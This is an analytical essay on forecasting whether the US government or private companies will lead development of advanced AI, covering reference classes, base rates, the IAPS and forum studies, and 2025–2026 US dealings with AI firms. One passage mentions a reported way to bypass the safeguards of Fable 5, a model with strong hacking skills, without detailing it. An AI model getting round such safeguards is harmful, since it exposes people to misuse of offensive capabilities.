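# Using past technologies to forecast whether government or private companies will develop a strategic technology

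## What is being forecast, and what past cases can tell us

A strategic technology is one that a state regards as important to its security or to its power relative to other states. The atomic bomb is the clearest example, but rockets, computers and aircraft also qualify. Very different organisations have produced these technologies. The US Army ran the project that built the bomb, while two brothers with a bicycle business built the first successful airplane without government support. Many cases fall between these two. For example, a University of Pennsylvania team made up mostly of academics built ENIAC, an early electronic computer, under a military contract.

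The question is whether a government or a private company will direct the development of the next strategic technology. Directing a project means deciding whether the work goes ahead and what happens to the result, not just funding or regulating it. A forecaster has to define this before counting past cases.

Forecasters now ask this question mostly about advanced artificial intelligence, because private companies build it and governments increasingly treat it as strategic. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) describes the lack of state involvement in AI as a departure from nuclear weapons, space exploration and telecommunications. If that comparison is right, AI could be an exception to the older pattern, or governments may not have become involved yet. Outside observers can't tell which is true until quite late.

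The answer matters because different policies suit the two outcomes. A government can influence a company's project through regulation, liability law and purchasing, whereas a project of its own raises problems of chain of command, secrecy, and how much the legislature can see. Someone who writes a plan for securing a national AI laboratory is assuming that there will be one. Bill Anderson-Samways and Oscar Delaney (2025), in *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development*, observe that policy researchers already make such assumptions, usually without giving a probability. They also warn that overconfident claims could be self-fulfilling. If other countries believe that an American government project is imminent, they may start their own, and an arms race could follow. Some work is useful in either case, such as protecting a model's weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained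 AI system) from theft, but the value of much other work depends on whether a company or the government is in charge.

### One analogy or many cases

There are two ways to make this kind of forecast. The inside view starts from the details of the case, such as which companies lead, what the president wants, and how much money Congress would approve. The outside view starts from how similar cases turned out and considers those details later. A family planning a kitchen renovation takes the inside view if it estimates the time by adding up the tasks, and the outside view if it looks at how long the neighbours' renovations took. The outside view will probably give it a longer and more accurate estimate.

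The distinction comes from research by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky in the 1970s on why intuitive predictions go wrong. They separated information about the particular case from information about how outcomes were distributed across similar cases, and argued that people rely on the first and neglect the second. In a later article, Kahneman and Dan Lovallo named the two approaches the "inside view" and the "outside view".

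A reference class is a set of past cases that share a relevant feature with the case being forecast. The base rate is the share of those cases that had the outcome in question. If a government led *k* of the *n* past technologies in a class, the base rate of government leadership is *k*/*n*.

People who argue from history often rely on a single case instead of a reference class. A forecaster who considers only the atomic bomb has *k* = 1 and *n* = 1 and concludes that the government is certain to lead, while one who considers only the Wright brothers' airplane has *k* = 0 and *n* = 1 and concludes that it never will. Both reason correctly from the evidence they use, so their disagreement tends to remain unresolved. Suppose they instead list ten technologies, including the bomb and the airplane, and agree that a government led three of them. With these invented numbers, the base rate is 30%,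 and neither original case settles the matter by itself.

A larger class also reduces the effect of misjudging a single case. One misjudgement changes the rate by 100 percentage points in a class of one, by ten in a class of ten, and by a little under three in a class of 35. But adding cases doesn't reduce the error if the forecaster applies a bad rule to every case.

The past technologies in a reference class should share a feature that is relevant to who led the work. Inventions whose names begin with the letter A have a base rate, but it is no use for forecasting because spelling has nothing to do with who develops a technology. Anderson-Samways and Delaney use the standard test, taken from the philosopher James Franklin, that a feature is relevant if it plausibly correlates with the outcome. Cost passes this test because few private firms can pay for the very largest projects. Breadth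 of commercial use also passes, but it favors private development, because a technology with many profitable uses gives companies a reason to build it themselves. Advanced AI may well be both expensive and commercially broad, which would put it in several reference classes at once, and the forecaster's choice among them would affect the forecast.

Forecasting from reference classes can be trusted fairly well over short horizons. Reference classes are a standard tool of "superforecasters", people with unusually good records in forecasting tournaments, and Anderson-Samways and Delaney cite evidence that such people outpredict subject experts on questions that resolve within about a year. For horizons of a decade or more, they found little evidence. The one long-range study of superforecasters they cite dealt with slow-moving political variables, and they doubt that its results apply to a question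 like theirs. Strategic technologies are also rare, and each appeared under its own political circumstances, so the reference class will always be small and its members somewhat unlike one another. A base rate is therefore best treated as a starting point and then adjusted using the inside view, meaning the details of the particular case.

### The dispute over AI

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, has made the most forceful prediction of a government project. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, he wrote that the United States would have "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. He expects the leading laboratories to merge more or less voluntarily, Congress to appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power, and the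 core research team to move to a secure site. He thinks the arrangement might resemble the Defense Department's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin rather than outright nationalisation.

Aschenbrenner's historical argument relies mostly on the Manhattan Project. The US government responded slowly to the first warnings about a bomb, and the physicist Enrico Fermi waited months for a $6,000 grant. Once most of the scientists involved believed that a bomb was within reach, the government began a full-scale effort. Aschenbrenner expects the same sequence in AI, with alarming demonstrations taking the place of the physicists' experimental results. He also cites the spring of 2020, when Congress went within weeks from indifference to the pandemic to spending more than a tenth of GDP on it. His practical argument, which doesn't rely on precedent, is that a private company cannot keep its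 models from Chinese spies and that no democracy would leave a decisive weapon under the sole command of a company's chief executive.

Others share parts of Aschenbrenner's view. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* cites a finding by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, that it may be impossible to stop determined states from stealing model weights without government assistance. This only partly supports the practical half of Aschenbrenner's case, because helping with security involves much less than running the project.

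The main historical reply is that his conclusion does not follow even if we grant his premises. Electricity was immensely powerful, spread fast, and became essential to every army, yet no government set up a Manhattan Project for it. The same was largely true of explosives and steel. In each case the state became a customer, often not the largest one, and left most production to private companies. It could do this because military secrets usually concern the last few steps of manufacture. A stealth bomber needs electricity and jet engines, but a rival who has both still cannot build one without the blueprints and the engineers. On this account nuclear weapons are the outlier, since the state oversees an unusually large share of their supply chain.

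People who make this reply sometimes also list computing and the internet as private technologies, but that claim is too strong. The military funded important early work on both, and whether that makes them government-led is a matter of interpretation. Electricity and steel are safer examples of private technologies.

The two sides disagree on a factual question, whether a trained AI model is a general input, like electric current, or something close to a finished weapon. If it is a general input, it becomes militarily useful only after someone combines it with secret data and specialised tools, so the state can guard those additions and leave the model to the market. If it is close to a finished weapon, guarding the additions is pointless. Defenders of Aschenbrenner's view point out that the additions have so far been cheap, taking a few engineers some months, whereas the computing clusters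 that train the largest models may come to cost $100 billion. Training would then be the expensive and visible step, as uranium enrichment is for a bomb, and the one a government would want to control. Officials may also grasp the technology's importance only when several companies already have it, too late to lead its development, which would suit neither side.

Both camps make the mistake shown in the toy example. Aschenbrenner relies on one project, and his critics respond with a handful of technologies that they picked because the state had not led them. Neither side has counted how often the state led across a broader set of cases.

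Users of Metaculus, a website that pools its users' forecasts, give a government project a low chance of developing the first transformative AI, meaning AI with effects on roughly the scale of the industrial revolution. On the question *What type of research group will develop the first transformative AI?* (2023), the forecast for a government project was 13% when Anderson-Samways and Delaney consulted it in 2025. By July of that year it was 15%, against 76% for a for-profit company. The six options added up to 106%, so a difference of a point or two is not meaningful.

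Metaculus has more recent forecasts on a related question, *Will the research group that is responsible for developing the first AGI...* (2021). In October 2024, users gave a 10% chance that the group would belong to a government project. In 2026 the figure was 11%, from 97 forecasters, with 87% on the companion question about a for-profit corporation. The forecast hardly changed over a period when, if Aschenbrenner was right, the US government should have been starting to recognise the importance of AGI. This is slight evidence against his view, and it is weaker than it would otherwise be because the question is not scheduled to resolve until 2099 and forecasters have little reason to keep their forecasts up to date.

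Whether 11% is too low depends on which event is being forecast. In November 2025, Metaculus users put the chance at 20% on *Will the US government take control of any US AI company or project before 2029?* (2025). In 2026, their median date for the launch of a "Manhattan/Apollo project toward AGI" was February 2028, within Aschenbrenner's window. These figures can all be right, because a government can launch a project and lose the race to a company, or seize a company after the decisive system is finished. The questions about the first AGI and the first transformative AI also don't name a country, so a Chinese state project would count as well as an American one.

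### Two attempts to count

Two studies have tried to replace the duelling analogies with a count, and both deal with the United States.

The earlier study is a base-rate analysis from 2024, written during a research fellowship and posted on a public forum. The author asked whether the US government will control the first AGI, and started from 27.5 important innovations (the count allows fractions of a case) dated between 1886 and 2023, including the automobile, the laser and the first synthetic virus. The author calculated the overall share that the government controlled, then examined whether that share has fallen over time, whether the US share of world research spending has declined, and whether war or high cost makes government control more common. The author presents the study as exploratory, and as an input for other researchers more than a forecast to act on.

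The later one is the 2025 report by Anderson-Samways and Delaney for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. Their target, which they call AIR-10, is narrower than AGI. It is an AI system that speeds up leading teams' research on AI algorithms tenfold. They asked how likely it is that a project led by the US government builds and acquires the first such system, assuming it first appears in the United States by the end of 2035. They assembled 35 American innovations in five reference classes, then held a three-hour online workshop with six professional forecasters and five experts on US AI policy. The participants gave their own estimates, saw the historical data, debated, and revised their estimates. The resulting forecast is therefore the judgement of eleven people who had looked at base rates, rather than a base rate itself.

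The two studies are less independent than they look. The forum study took its cases, and most of their coding, from an unpublished collection that Anderson-Samways compiled in 2023. That collection had three categories, which are also three of the five IAPS classes: general-purpose technologies, ambitious scientific projects and dual-use technologies (those with both beneficial and harmful applications). Delaney also commented on drafts of the forum study. Where the studies agree, the shared source may be the reason. Their disagreements are more informative because they show how the results for overlapping histories change with the definition of government leadership, the list of cases, or both.

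## Deciding what counts as government-led

A government can take part in developing a technology in at least six ways. It can pay for the work, decide when the work starts and stops, employ the people who do it, own the result, be the main buyer, or regulate the technology. People call a project "government-led" if the government plays any of these roles, so two people who disagree about whether governments led most past projects may have different roles in mind.

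A government often has only some of the roles in developing a technology, such as funding, directing, regulating, buying or owning. A research council that gives a physicist a grant pays for the work, but the physicist decides what to study and usually publishes the result for anyone to use. An aviation regulator can ground every aircraft of one type without having paid for, designed or bought any of them. An army that buys most of a company's output strongly influences what the company makes next, but the company can turn down an order and may keep the patents. A government can also own a laboratory without running it. The US Department of Energy owns Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, but a private partner operates it.

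To code past cases (assign each a value such as "government-led" or "private"), a researcher needs a written rule for which of these roles counts as leading. Without one, the researcher will choose a role anew for each case, probably without noticing, and the final count will combine cases judged by different standards. The choice of rule can also change the count a lot. If government funding is enough, almost every case is government-led, because governments pay for so much basic research. Far fewer cases qualify if government employees must do the work.

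### The IAPS test

Anderson-Samways and Delaney require two of the six roles. They count a project as government-led if the US government decides whether and when development starts and stops and also acquires the final system, which lets it decide whether and how to deploy that system. They require both roles because an AI system can do harm during training as well as after release, so a government with a say at only one stage could not manage all of the risk.

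To meet the start/stop criterion, the government needs official authority over when training begins and ends, but a company's engineers can still choose the data and do all the training. To meet the acquisition criterion, some part of the government needs a copy of the system that it can deploy as it sees fit. The contractor may keep another copy, and most of the government may never see the system.

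Anderson-Samways and Delaney give two hypothetical cases that don't count as government-led. In case A, the White House receives a daily report on a leading company's training run and can order the company to stop. The President never does, and the company finishes and releases the model. The government has the authority to stop the project but acquires nothing. In case B, the government has no part in the training, but a law requires any company whose model has certain features, such as military importance, to give the government a copy. The government acquires the model but decides nothing about its development. A single project that combined the two arrangements could count as government-led.

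Case A shows that a power can count even if nobody uses it. *Whether governments will control AGI is important and neglected* argues that current laws appear adequate for the US government to take control of AGI as a national-security technology. But if a law the President could invoke one day were enough, every American AI project would already meet the start/stop criterion and only acquisition would be left to test, which can't be the intention. A more sensible reading is that the government must already hold authority over the particular project, as it does in case A, not just a general power that it might first have to defend in court. The wording is somewhat ambiguous, so anyone who applies the test to dozens of past technologies should record which reading they used.

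A government also fails the test if it acquires the first AIR-10 system after a company has finished it, or builds a stronger system later. Three of the eleven workshop participants thought the government was more likely to step in once the system existed and its importance was obvious. So the answer to this question could be "no" even if the Pentagon were running the system a month after its completion.

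### Five forms of government project

Anderson-Samways and Delaney divide government-led projects into five forms, which do not overlap:

1. In a government-led consortium, the government coordinates two or more laboratories in one centralised project, whoever owns them.
2. In a government lab project, a single government laboratory does everything from beginning to end.
3. In a nationalisation, the project begins in one private laboratory, and a government laboratory takes it over and completes it.
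4. In a private contractor project, one private laboratory voluntarily signs a contract with the government and does the whole project itself.
5. In legal compulsion, the government uses the law to force one private laboratory to develop the system.

A "project" here runs from the start of the training run, through any later refinement, until the system reaches AIR-10. The classification of a takeover therefore depends on when it happens. If the government seizes a company before the decisive training run begins, the result is a government lab project. A seizure during the run is a nationalisation, and if the seizure comes after the run has produced the system, the project does not count as government-led.

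A company counts as a contractor, rather than as compelled, if it willingly accepted the original contract. It is still a contractor if the President later uses Title I of the Defense Production Act of 1950 to make it put that contract ahead of its other work. A company that signed under heavy political pressure is also a contractor, provided that officials did not use a legal instrument to force it to sign.

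The consortium is the loosest of the five forms, since any two laboratories qualify. Two participants remarked that this alone made it more likely than the others, and on average the group rated it the most likely form and legal compulsion the least likely. The participants seem to have understood the categories in the same way. A person's forecasts for the five forms should add up to their forecast for a government-led project of any kind. For seven of the eleven participants they did so exactly, for three they were off by one percentage point, and for one they were off by eight.

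### Half of the important decisions

The 2024 forum study uses a single threshold instead of two criteria. It counts a technology as controlled by the US government if the government can make at least half of the important development and deployment decisions in the period just before the first successful version. A joint project with a company or an ally qualifies if the US government has at least half of the say, even if it shares the intellectual property. According to the study, the regulatory power the US government had over AI in 2024 does not meet this threshold.

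The two rules will usually agree, but it's easy to think of cases where they don't. Suppose a law required official approval for every large training run and every release, but didn't give the government a copy of the model. The government would probably be in control under the forum study's rule, since those are two of the biggest decisions, but the project would be private under the IAPS test because the government never acquires the model.

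"Half" is also less precise than it sounds, because the study doesn't list which decisions to count. Suppose a researcher lists four: when to start, when to stop, when to release, and what uses to allow. If the government makes two of them, its share is 50% and the case counts as government-led. If the researcher also lists the choice of research method, which the company makes, the government's share falls to 40% even though the project hasn't changed.

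The forum study can handle shared control better. Its author gave fractional values to technologies that several parties developed together, which is why it counts 7.7 government-controlled cases. The author also recorded separately who completed the work. Government employees completed about 6 of the 7.7, and contractors completed the remaining 1.7. Anderson-Samways and Delaney, by contrast, found that consortia and private contracts were the most common forms of government-led project. Part of this apparent conflict comes from classifying the same project differently. The forum author treated everyone on the atomic bomb project as a government employee, whatever their home institution, while Anderson-Samways and Delaney give the project as an example of a consortium.

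### What a yes-or-no answer leaves out

Anderson-Samways and Delaney considered treating government leadership as a matter of degree but decided against it because it would have been hard to get numerical forecasts from people. A yes-or-no outcome can be scored. If a forecaster gives a 30% chance to a government-led project and a company develops the technology first, the squared error is (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09. If the government leads, it is (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49. Lower scores are better, and averaging them over many questions shows whose forecasts are more reliable. A prediction that the state will be "heavily involved" can't be scored this way. A base rate also needs a rule for counting each case, and yes-or-no is the simplest.

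A yes-or-no answer about whether a technology was government-led can miss most of what happens. In 2024 Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke, two AI policy researchers, proposed the term "soft nationalization" for the US government gaining control of AI companies through many small measures. They listed thirteen groups of measures, including reporting duties, limits on training, vetting of customers, security requirements for staff, control over computing power, and shareholdings. These range from ordinary regulation to near-command. Cheng and Katzke expect officials to combine them as national-security worries grow, and to take full ownership only as a last resort, since the companies are enormous and their AI laboratories are closely integrated with the rest of their business.

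A yes-or-no outcome would miss the steps toward government control, even if the process ended in something close to ownership, as it plausibly could. If officials came to believe that a company was about to build something that could decide a war, they would probably find a way around the legal and financial obstacles, and a government that used all its powers over the company at once would be hard to distinguish from an owner.

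Suppose Washington obtains mandatory reporting one year, a say over customers the next, and a veto over releases the year after. The IAPS test gives "no" all three times, so a forecaster who predicted "no" gets an excellent score, even though a company that was free to sell what it liked at the start has lost much of that freedom by the end. The obvious remedy is to record the six roles separately and derive the yes-or-no answer from them, which requires more judgement calls per case but loses less information.

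The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, an analysis from mid-2026, divides the same process into stages. The government first gains visibility through model evaluations and incident reports. It then attaches conditions to training and release, and later integrates the companies into classified and military work. It nationalises them outright only if these measures disappoint it or a crisis intervenes. On this account, soft nationalisation is already under way in the United States, and who holds the authority to release a model matters regardless of who owns the company.

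### American arrangements in 2025 and 2026

The US government made or threatened several arrangements with AI and chip companies in these two years. None of them passes the IAPS test, but they fail it in different ways.

The Defense Department came closest to meeting the acquisition criterion. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, held a $200 million Pentagon contract but refused to let its technology be used for mass domestic surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act unless the company accepted the Pentagon's terms by that Friday (Rozenshtein 2026, *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*).

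Reports differed on what he wanted from the Act. Bloomberg's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026) reported that officials meant to use the existing software whether or not Anthropic agreed. The Week's *Hegseth gives Anthropic ultimatum on guardrails* quotes the news site Axios as reporting that the Act would force the company to tailor its model to the military's needs. If the Pentagon had taken Claude as it was and deployed it freely, that would have met the acquisition criterion but not the start/stop criterion, much as in case B, because Anthropic had already trained the model on its own initiative. An order to build a tailored version comes closer to legal compulsion. It still falls short if the company only adapts a model it had started training on its own, since the IAPS definition counts a project from the beginning of the training run.

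Hegseth then did the opposite and shut Anthropic out. On 3 March he declared its products a supply-chain risk, and his department ordered their removal from its systems within 180 days. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* reports that a federal judge in California set aside a parallel designation under a different statute in August, but an appeals court in Washington upheld the March decision by two votes to one in September. The majority held that Anthropic had "manipulated" Claude by training restrictions into it, whatever the company's motives. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) points out that the ruling does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the federal government. The dispute illustrates the difference between buying a technology and acquiring it. The Pentagon could pay for Claude or stop paying, but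 it could not make Claude do what Anthropic had trained it not to do.

An executive order in June 2026 set up a voluntary 30-day pathway for companies to give the government access to new models before release, but did not require a licence. Officials who test a model under such terms have not acquired it, because they cannot deploy it as they like and the company remains free to train and launch what it wants. The Cairo Review adds that executives reportedly now believe the government expects early access. A coding rule based on official authority will miss this kind of informal pressure.

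The government went further with Fable 5, the publicly available version of an Anthropic model with strong hacking skills. It directed a temporary restriction on access, citing a way to bypass the model's safeguards, although Anthropic had judged the model ready for release. The government gained neither its own copy of the model nor any say over training, so the case meets neither IAPS criterion. The forum study's rule, however, counts this as one important deployment decision made by the government. If such interventions became routine and officials could also veto training runs, the government would make half of the decisions, but the answer under the IAPS criteria would still be "no". Fable 5 is also hard to classify under any rule that assumes an identifiable decision-maker, because cloud providers, AI laboratories, intelligence agencies and White House officials seem to have improvised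 the process between them.

Owning part of a company does not necessarily give a government control over it. In August 2025 the US government agreed to invest up to $8.9 billion in the chipmaker Intel for a stake of roughly 10%. CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*, which takes its count from the Cato Institute, a think tank, reports that Intel accounts for most of the money. Intel makes chips, not leading AI models, and a shareholder with a tenth of the company cannot decide what it develops. The stake meets neither IAPS criterion and gives the government control over far fewer than half of the decisions.

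The same administration holds a "golden share" in U.S. Steel, which lets it veto some corporate decisions. Kim's *Why we need a TVA for AI* mentions current proposals to use both kinds of instrument for AI. Nonvoting shares would pass some of the profits to the public, and golden shares would let a government block a decision that threatened public safety. A large nonvoting stake would leave the company's managers as free as before. A golden share that covered training runs could meet the start/stop criterion at almost no cost to the Treasury, although the government would still need a copy of the model to pass the whole test.

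For the same reason, the talk of federal stakes in AI companies during 2026 is weak evidence about control. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, reportedly discussed giving the government 5% of the company and suggested that rivals contribute similar stakes to a public fund. PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026) found no such talks at Anthropic in July. In November, according to Mint's *'Maybe I should do it'*, Trump said it was "probably not too late" to take a stake in Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips. CBS News reports that by then the White House had already been instrumental in getting Nvidia's chief executive reinstated. If that is right, the government helped decide who would run the company without owning any of it, and neither study's rule would capture that influence.

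The Genesis Mission looks more like a government project than anything else on the list. Trump launched it in November 2025 to apply AI to scientific research under the Department of Energy. Townhall's *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026), an opinion piece, says several leading developers have committed $2.4 billion worth of computing power. That gives the government resources for its own research, but no authority over the models those companies train for themselves and no free use of them. If the department's laboratories trained their own models under the programme, those models could well pass both criteria, but they would count towards the forecast only if one of them were the first AIR-10 system.

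In the White House accord of September 2026, AI companies promised to police themselves and to admit outside evaluators to their laboratories. Trump called it "morally binding", according to Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026). The evaluators can see what a company is doing, but the accord gives the President no power to stop it. The government therefore has less power than in case A, and it doesn't acquire a model. The Townhall piece proposes a second accord in which each company would reserve at least 75% of its computing power for customers and researchers instead of self-improving AI. This would affect development itself, since how much computing power to spend on research is one of a laboratory's most important decisions. But the companies would still make that decision unless the promise became enforceable.

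On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force that coordinates federal agencies, though he had earlier spoken of modelling it on the Space Force, a branch of the military. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads it with three other officials. Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026) reports that it has 120 days to recommend what role the federal government should have in overseeing AI. According to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*, it will not function as a research laboratory, so it has no model to build or acquire. It also has no announced power over training runs. Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'* notes that Clayton had rejected a pause in developing more advanced models a few days before the announcement, but his opinion does not give him authority over whether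 companies continue.

By late November 2026 there was no public sign of an American project that met both IAPS criteria. The closest proposal in Congress was a draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn that mentioned "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" for artificial superintelligence, which The Cairo Review interprets as early contingency planning. A secret project is possible. The atomic bomb project was secret, so a forecaster who relied on newspapers would have misclassified it until August 1945.

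### Ownership in the argument over nationalisation

People who argue for and against public ownership of AI companies disagree partly about what ownership would achieve. *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, by the journalist Ackerman (2026), calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that cannot be left to oligarchs. Some readers thought he was proposing a bailout, and he replied in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026) that he would never call for one. A bailout would make the government a payer, one of the six roles, and could leave the same people in charge, whereas Ackerman wants to take the companies away from them.

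Adam Thierer argues against government control of AI in R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He thinks that every major technological revolution brings calls for the state to manage a powerful technology centrally, or even to own it, and that the justifications are always safety, security, jobs and the sharing of wealth. He objects to central management with or without state ownership, so he would oppose strict controls that left every share in private hands, even though the IAPS test might still classify the resulting system as private.

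Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute raised a different worry with CBS News, about federal stakes in companies generally. He argued that the government is supposed to be a neutral referee between companies, but owning part of one gives it a reason to favour that company. If he is right, buying shares in an AI company could make the government a weaker regulator without giving it command of the company's research. Adding up the roles a government holds would then overstate its control.

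Of these positions, only Ackerman's involves a change that the IAPS test could detect, and only for models the company had not finished by the day of the seizure.

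## Choosing which past technologies to count

After defining what counts as government-led, a forecaster still has to choose which technologies to count. This choice can change the answer more than any dispute about how to classify a single case. In the IAPS data, the US government led 23% of past AI developments and 78% of very expensive projects. The first AIR-10 system will be an AI development and may well be very expensive, so either rate could apply.

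### One case, many classes

Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Any event belongs to many classes, the outcome is more common in some than in others, and there is no obvious rule for choosing between them. People usually treat the problem as an objection to frequentism, the view that a probability is a frequency within some class of events. Alan Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that the rival interpretations of probability have their own versions of it, including subjectivism, the view that a probability is a person's degree of confidence. If he is right, a forecaster can't avoid the problem by calling a number a personal judgement.

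Franklin (2010), in *Feature Selection Methods for Solving the Reference Class Problem*, gives a standard example of this problem. Quakers are usually pacifists, Republicans usually aren't, and Richard Nixon was both. Courts face the same difficulty. In *United States v. Shonubi*, a court had to estimate how much heroin a Nigerian smuggler had carried undetected through Kennedy Airport on seven earlier trips. It used the average amount carried by Nigerian smugglers caught there in the same period. Shonubi was also a toll collector on the George Washington Bridge, but the court had good reason not to use toll collectors as the reference class.

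Shonubi's job fails Franklin's test of relevance, since nobody would expect it to correlate with the amount of heroin a smuggler carries. A feature is also useless if another feature already supplies the same information. The right class is the set of cases that have all the relevant features. For Shonubi, that meant Nigerian smugglers at that airport in those years.

This works only if enough cases have all the relevant features. The reliability of an average improves with the square root of the number of cases, so halving the error takes four times as many. If the ideal class is tiny or empty, the forecaster has to use wider classes, which may give different rates. Franklin borrows an example in which 99% of Texans and 1% of philosophers are millionaires, and someone asks how likely a Texan philosopher is to be one. Nobody has a general solution to this problem. It hardly matters which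 wider class the forecaster uses if the rates are similar, but if they conflict, any way of combining them is unreliable, and the forecaster has to argue about which feature matters more.

This problem is severe in the AI forecast. The IAPS study uses five features, which can combine in 2⁵ = 32 ways, and has only 35 cases, or about one per combination. If AIR-10 turns out to have all five features, no past case will match it, because no past AI model cost anything close to 0.1% of US GDP.

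Statistical methods help less here than elsewhere. Cheng (2009), in *A Practical Solution to the Reference Class Problem*, suggested that courts compare the classes proposed by the two sides using a formula such as the Akaike Information Criterion. For a model with *k* adjustable parameters and a maximum likelihood *L* (how probable the best-fitting version makes the data), the criterion is 2*k* − 2 ln *L*. Lower is better, so it favours a close fit and penalises every extra parameter. With 35 cases it would probably select very few features, but that wouldn't show that the other features don't matter. *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* (2025) argues that statistical tools can reduce the problem when someone makes many predictions at once, but can't solve it for an individual case. Someone forecasting who will build the first AIR-10 system will see one outcome, so they can't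 check their classes the way an insurer can against the claims of a million drivers.

### The five IAPS classes

In *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development*, Anderson-Samways and Delaney use five classes rather than looking for a single best one. Each class is based on a feature that AIR-10 will or might have, and each is taken from a list that someone else had compiled. The last column below, which is not from the paper, gives the smallest whole-number count that produces each percentage.

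| Class | Expected effect on the chance of a government project | Government-led | Smallest matching count |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose technologies | Lowers it | 40% | 2 of 5 |
| Ambitious science and engineering goals | Raises it | 63% | 5 of 8 |
| Dual-use technologies | Could do either | 57% | 4 of 7 |
| Megaprojects | Raises it | 78% | 7 of 9 |
| Past AI developments | Lowers it | 23% | 3 of 13 |

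These counts add up to 42, but the dataset contains 35 innovations, possibly because some innovations belong to more than one class. The true counts could be different, but the classes are certainly small.

The general-purpose technologies come from *Economic Transformations* (2005), a book by the economists Richard Lipsey, Kenneth Carlaw and Clifford Bekar. They looked for technologies that start out with much room for improvement and end up with many uses and effects across the economy. They found about two dozen in some 10,000 years, starting with the domestication of plants and animals and including writing, iron and printing. Anderson-Samways and Delaney removed everything from before the Industrial Revolution, then nine later technologies because they were not developed in the United States alone: the steam engine, the factory system, electricity, the steamship, the railway, the internal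 combustion engine, the automobile, lean production and nanotechnology. That leaves the airplane, mass production, the computer, the internet and biotechnology. Anderson-Samways and Delaney expect the many commercial uses of such technologies to favour private development.

It isn't always clear which technologies count as general purpose technologies. Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey, in *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy*, define them by their technical characteristics instead of their effects on the whole economy, and accept that some marginal cases will stay uncertain. Economic historians can tolerate that uncertainty, but it matters more in a forecast based on a few cases. If two of five technologies were government-led, adding another government-led technology would raise the share from 40% to 50%, and removing one of the two would lower it to 25%.

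The ambitious goals come from Tom Davidson's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (2021), a report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. To estimate when AGI might arrive, Davidson collected technologies that a serious scientific or engineering field had explicitly tried to build and that experts thought feasible. His examples took a median of 75 years to complete. Anderson-Samways and Delaney dropped the steam engine, the periodic table, the structure of DNA, DNA sequencing, CRISPR gene editing, antibiotics and the Standard Model of particle physics, again because the work was not solely American. They cite economic theory suggesting that governments are more likely than companies to take on difficult work with an uncertain payoff.

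Anderson-Samways and Delaney took their dual-use technologies from a 2014 review of Canadian research policy by Williams-Jones, Olivier and Smith. They excluded seven of its examples as foreign or multinational: chlorine gas, sulphur mustard, an enhanced mousepox virus, the Human Genome Project, rational protein design, research on which hosts the H5N1 flu virus can infect, and nanotechnology. Six of the seven are chemical or biological, as one might expect from a review of risky research, and they have little in common with a large computing project. Anderson-Samways and Delaney admit that they can't predict the effect of dual use, since both armies and companies want dual-use technologies. That makes it the weakest of the five features under Franklin's test, because although it might correlate with who leads, nobody has given a reason why the correlation should go one way.

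The megaprojects come from a database of infrastructure costs by Brian Potter, who writes about construction. They are the projects that cost more than 0.1% of US GDP in the years when they ran, including the Manhattan and Apollo projects. High cost, like ambition, should make a government project more likely, but the two features overlap because very difficult projects also tend to be very expensive. The two high percentages may therefore reflect one underlying fact, and a forecaster who treats them as separate evidence would then count that fact twice.

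The last class comes from a dataset of notable AI models kept by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development. Anderson-Samways and Delaney kept the American models that had more than 1,000 citations and that Epoch considered historically significant. They point out that future progress may look very different from the past, but there may also be path dependence, because if companies built most earlier models, they have the staff, data and computers to build the next one. Unlike the other filters, the citation filter excludes classified systems, however good they are, because nobody outside the project can read about them. It therefore probably understates the government's share, although nobody can know by how much.

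### Which cases never reach the list

The citation filter is a form of selection bias, a distortion that arises when how cases get onto a list is linked to the outcome being counted. Lists of past technologies have several other forms.

The most basic problem with lists of inventions is that they contain only successes. In 1903 the War Department was paying for a flying machine designed by Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution. It fell into the Potomac on 8 December, nine days before the Wright brothers flew. A list of inventions counts the airplane as a private success and omits Langley's government-funded failure. It also omits the nuclear-powered bomber, on which the US government spent about $1 billion before cancelling it in 1961. Private failures are probably even harder to find, because companies don't have to account to Congress for the ideas they abandon.

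Whether this matters depends on the question. The IAPS forecast assumes that somebody builds AIR-10, so it needs the government's share of successes, and a list of successes is a reasonable place to look. But it can't tell you how likely a government project is to succeed once it exists. Suppose, with invented numbers, that governments attempted 10 technologies and completed 4, while companies attempted 60 and completed 12. The government's share of the successes is 4/16, or 25%. Its success rate is 40%, though, compared with 20% for the companies. Now suppose that one project of each kind starts, that their chances are independent, and that exactly one succeeds. The chance that it is the government's is

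(0.4 × 0.8) / (0.4 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.6) = 0.32/0.44 ≈ 73%.

A forecaster who had seen only the list of successes could not get from 25% to 73%. This would become a practical problem if the government announced its own AI project, because the forecaster would then know that the government was trying and would need to estimate its chance of winning.

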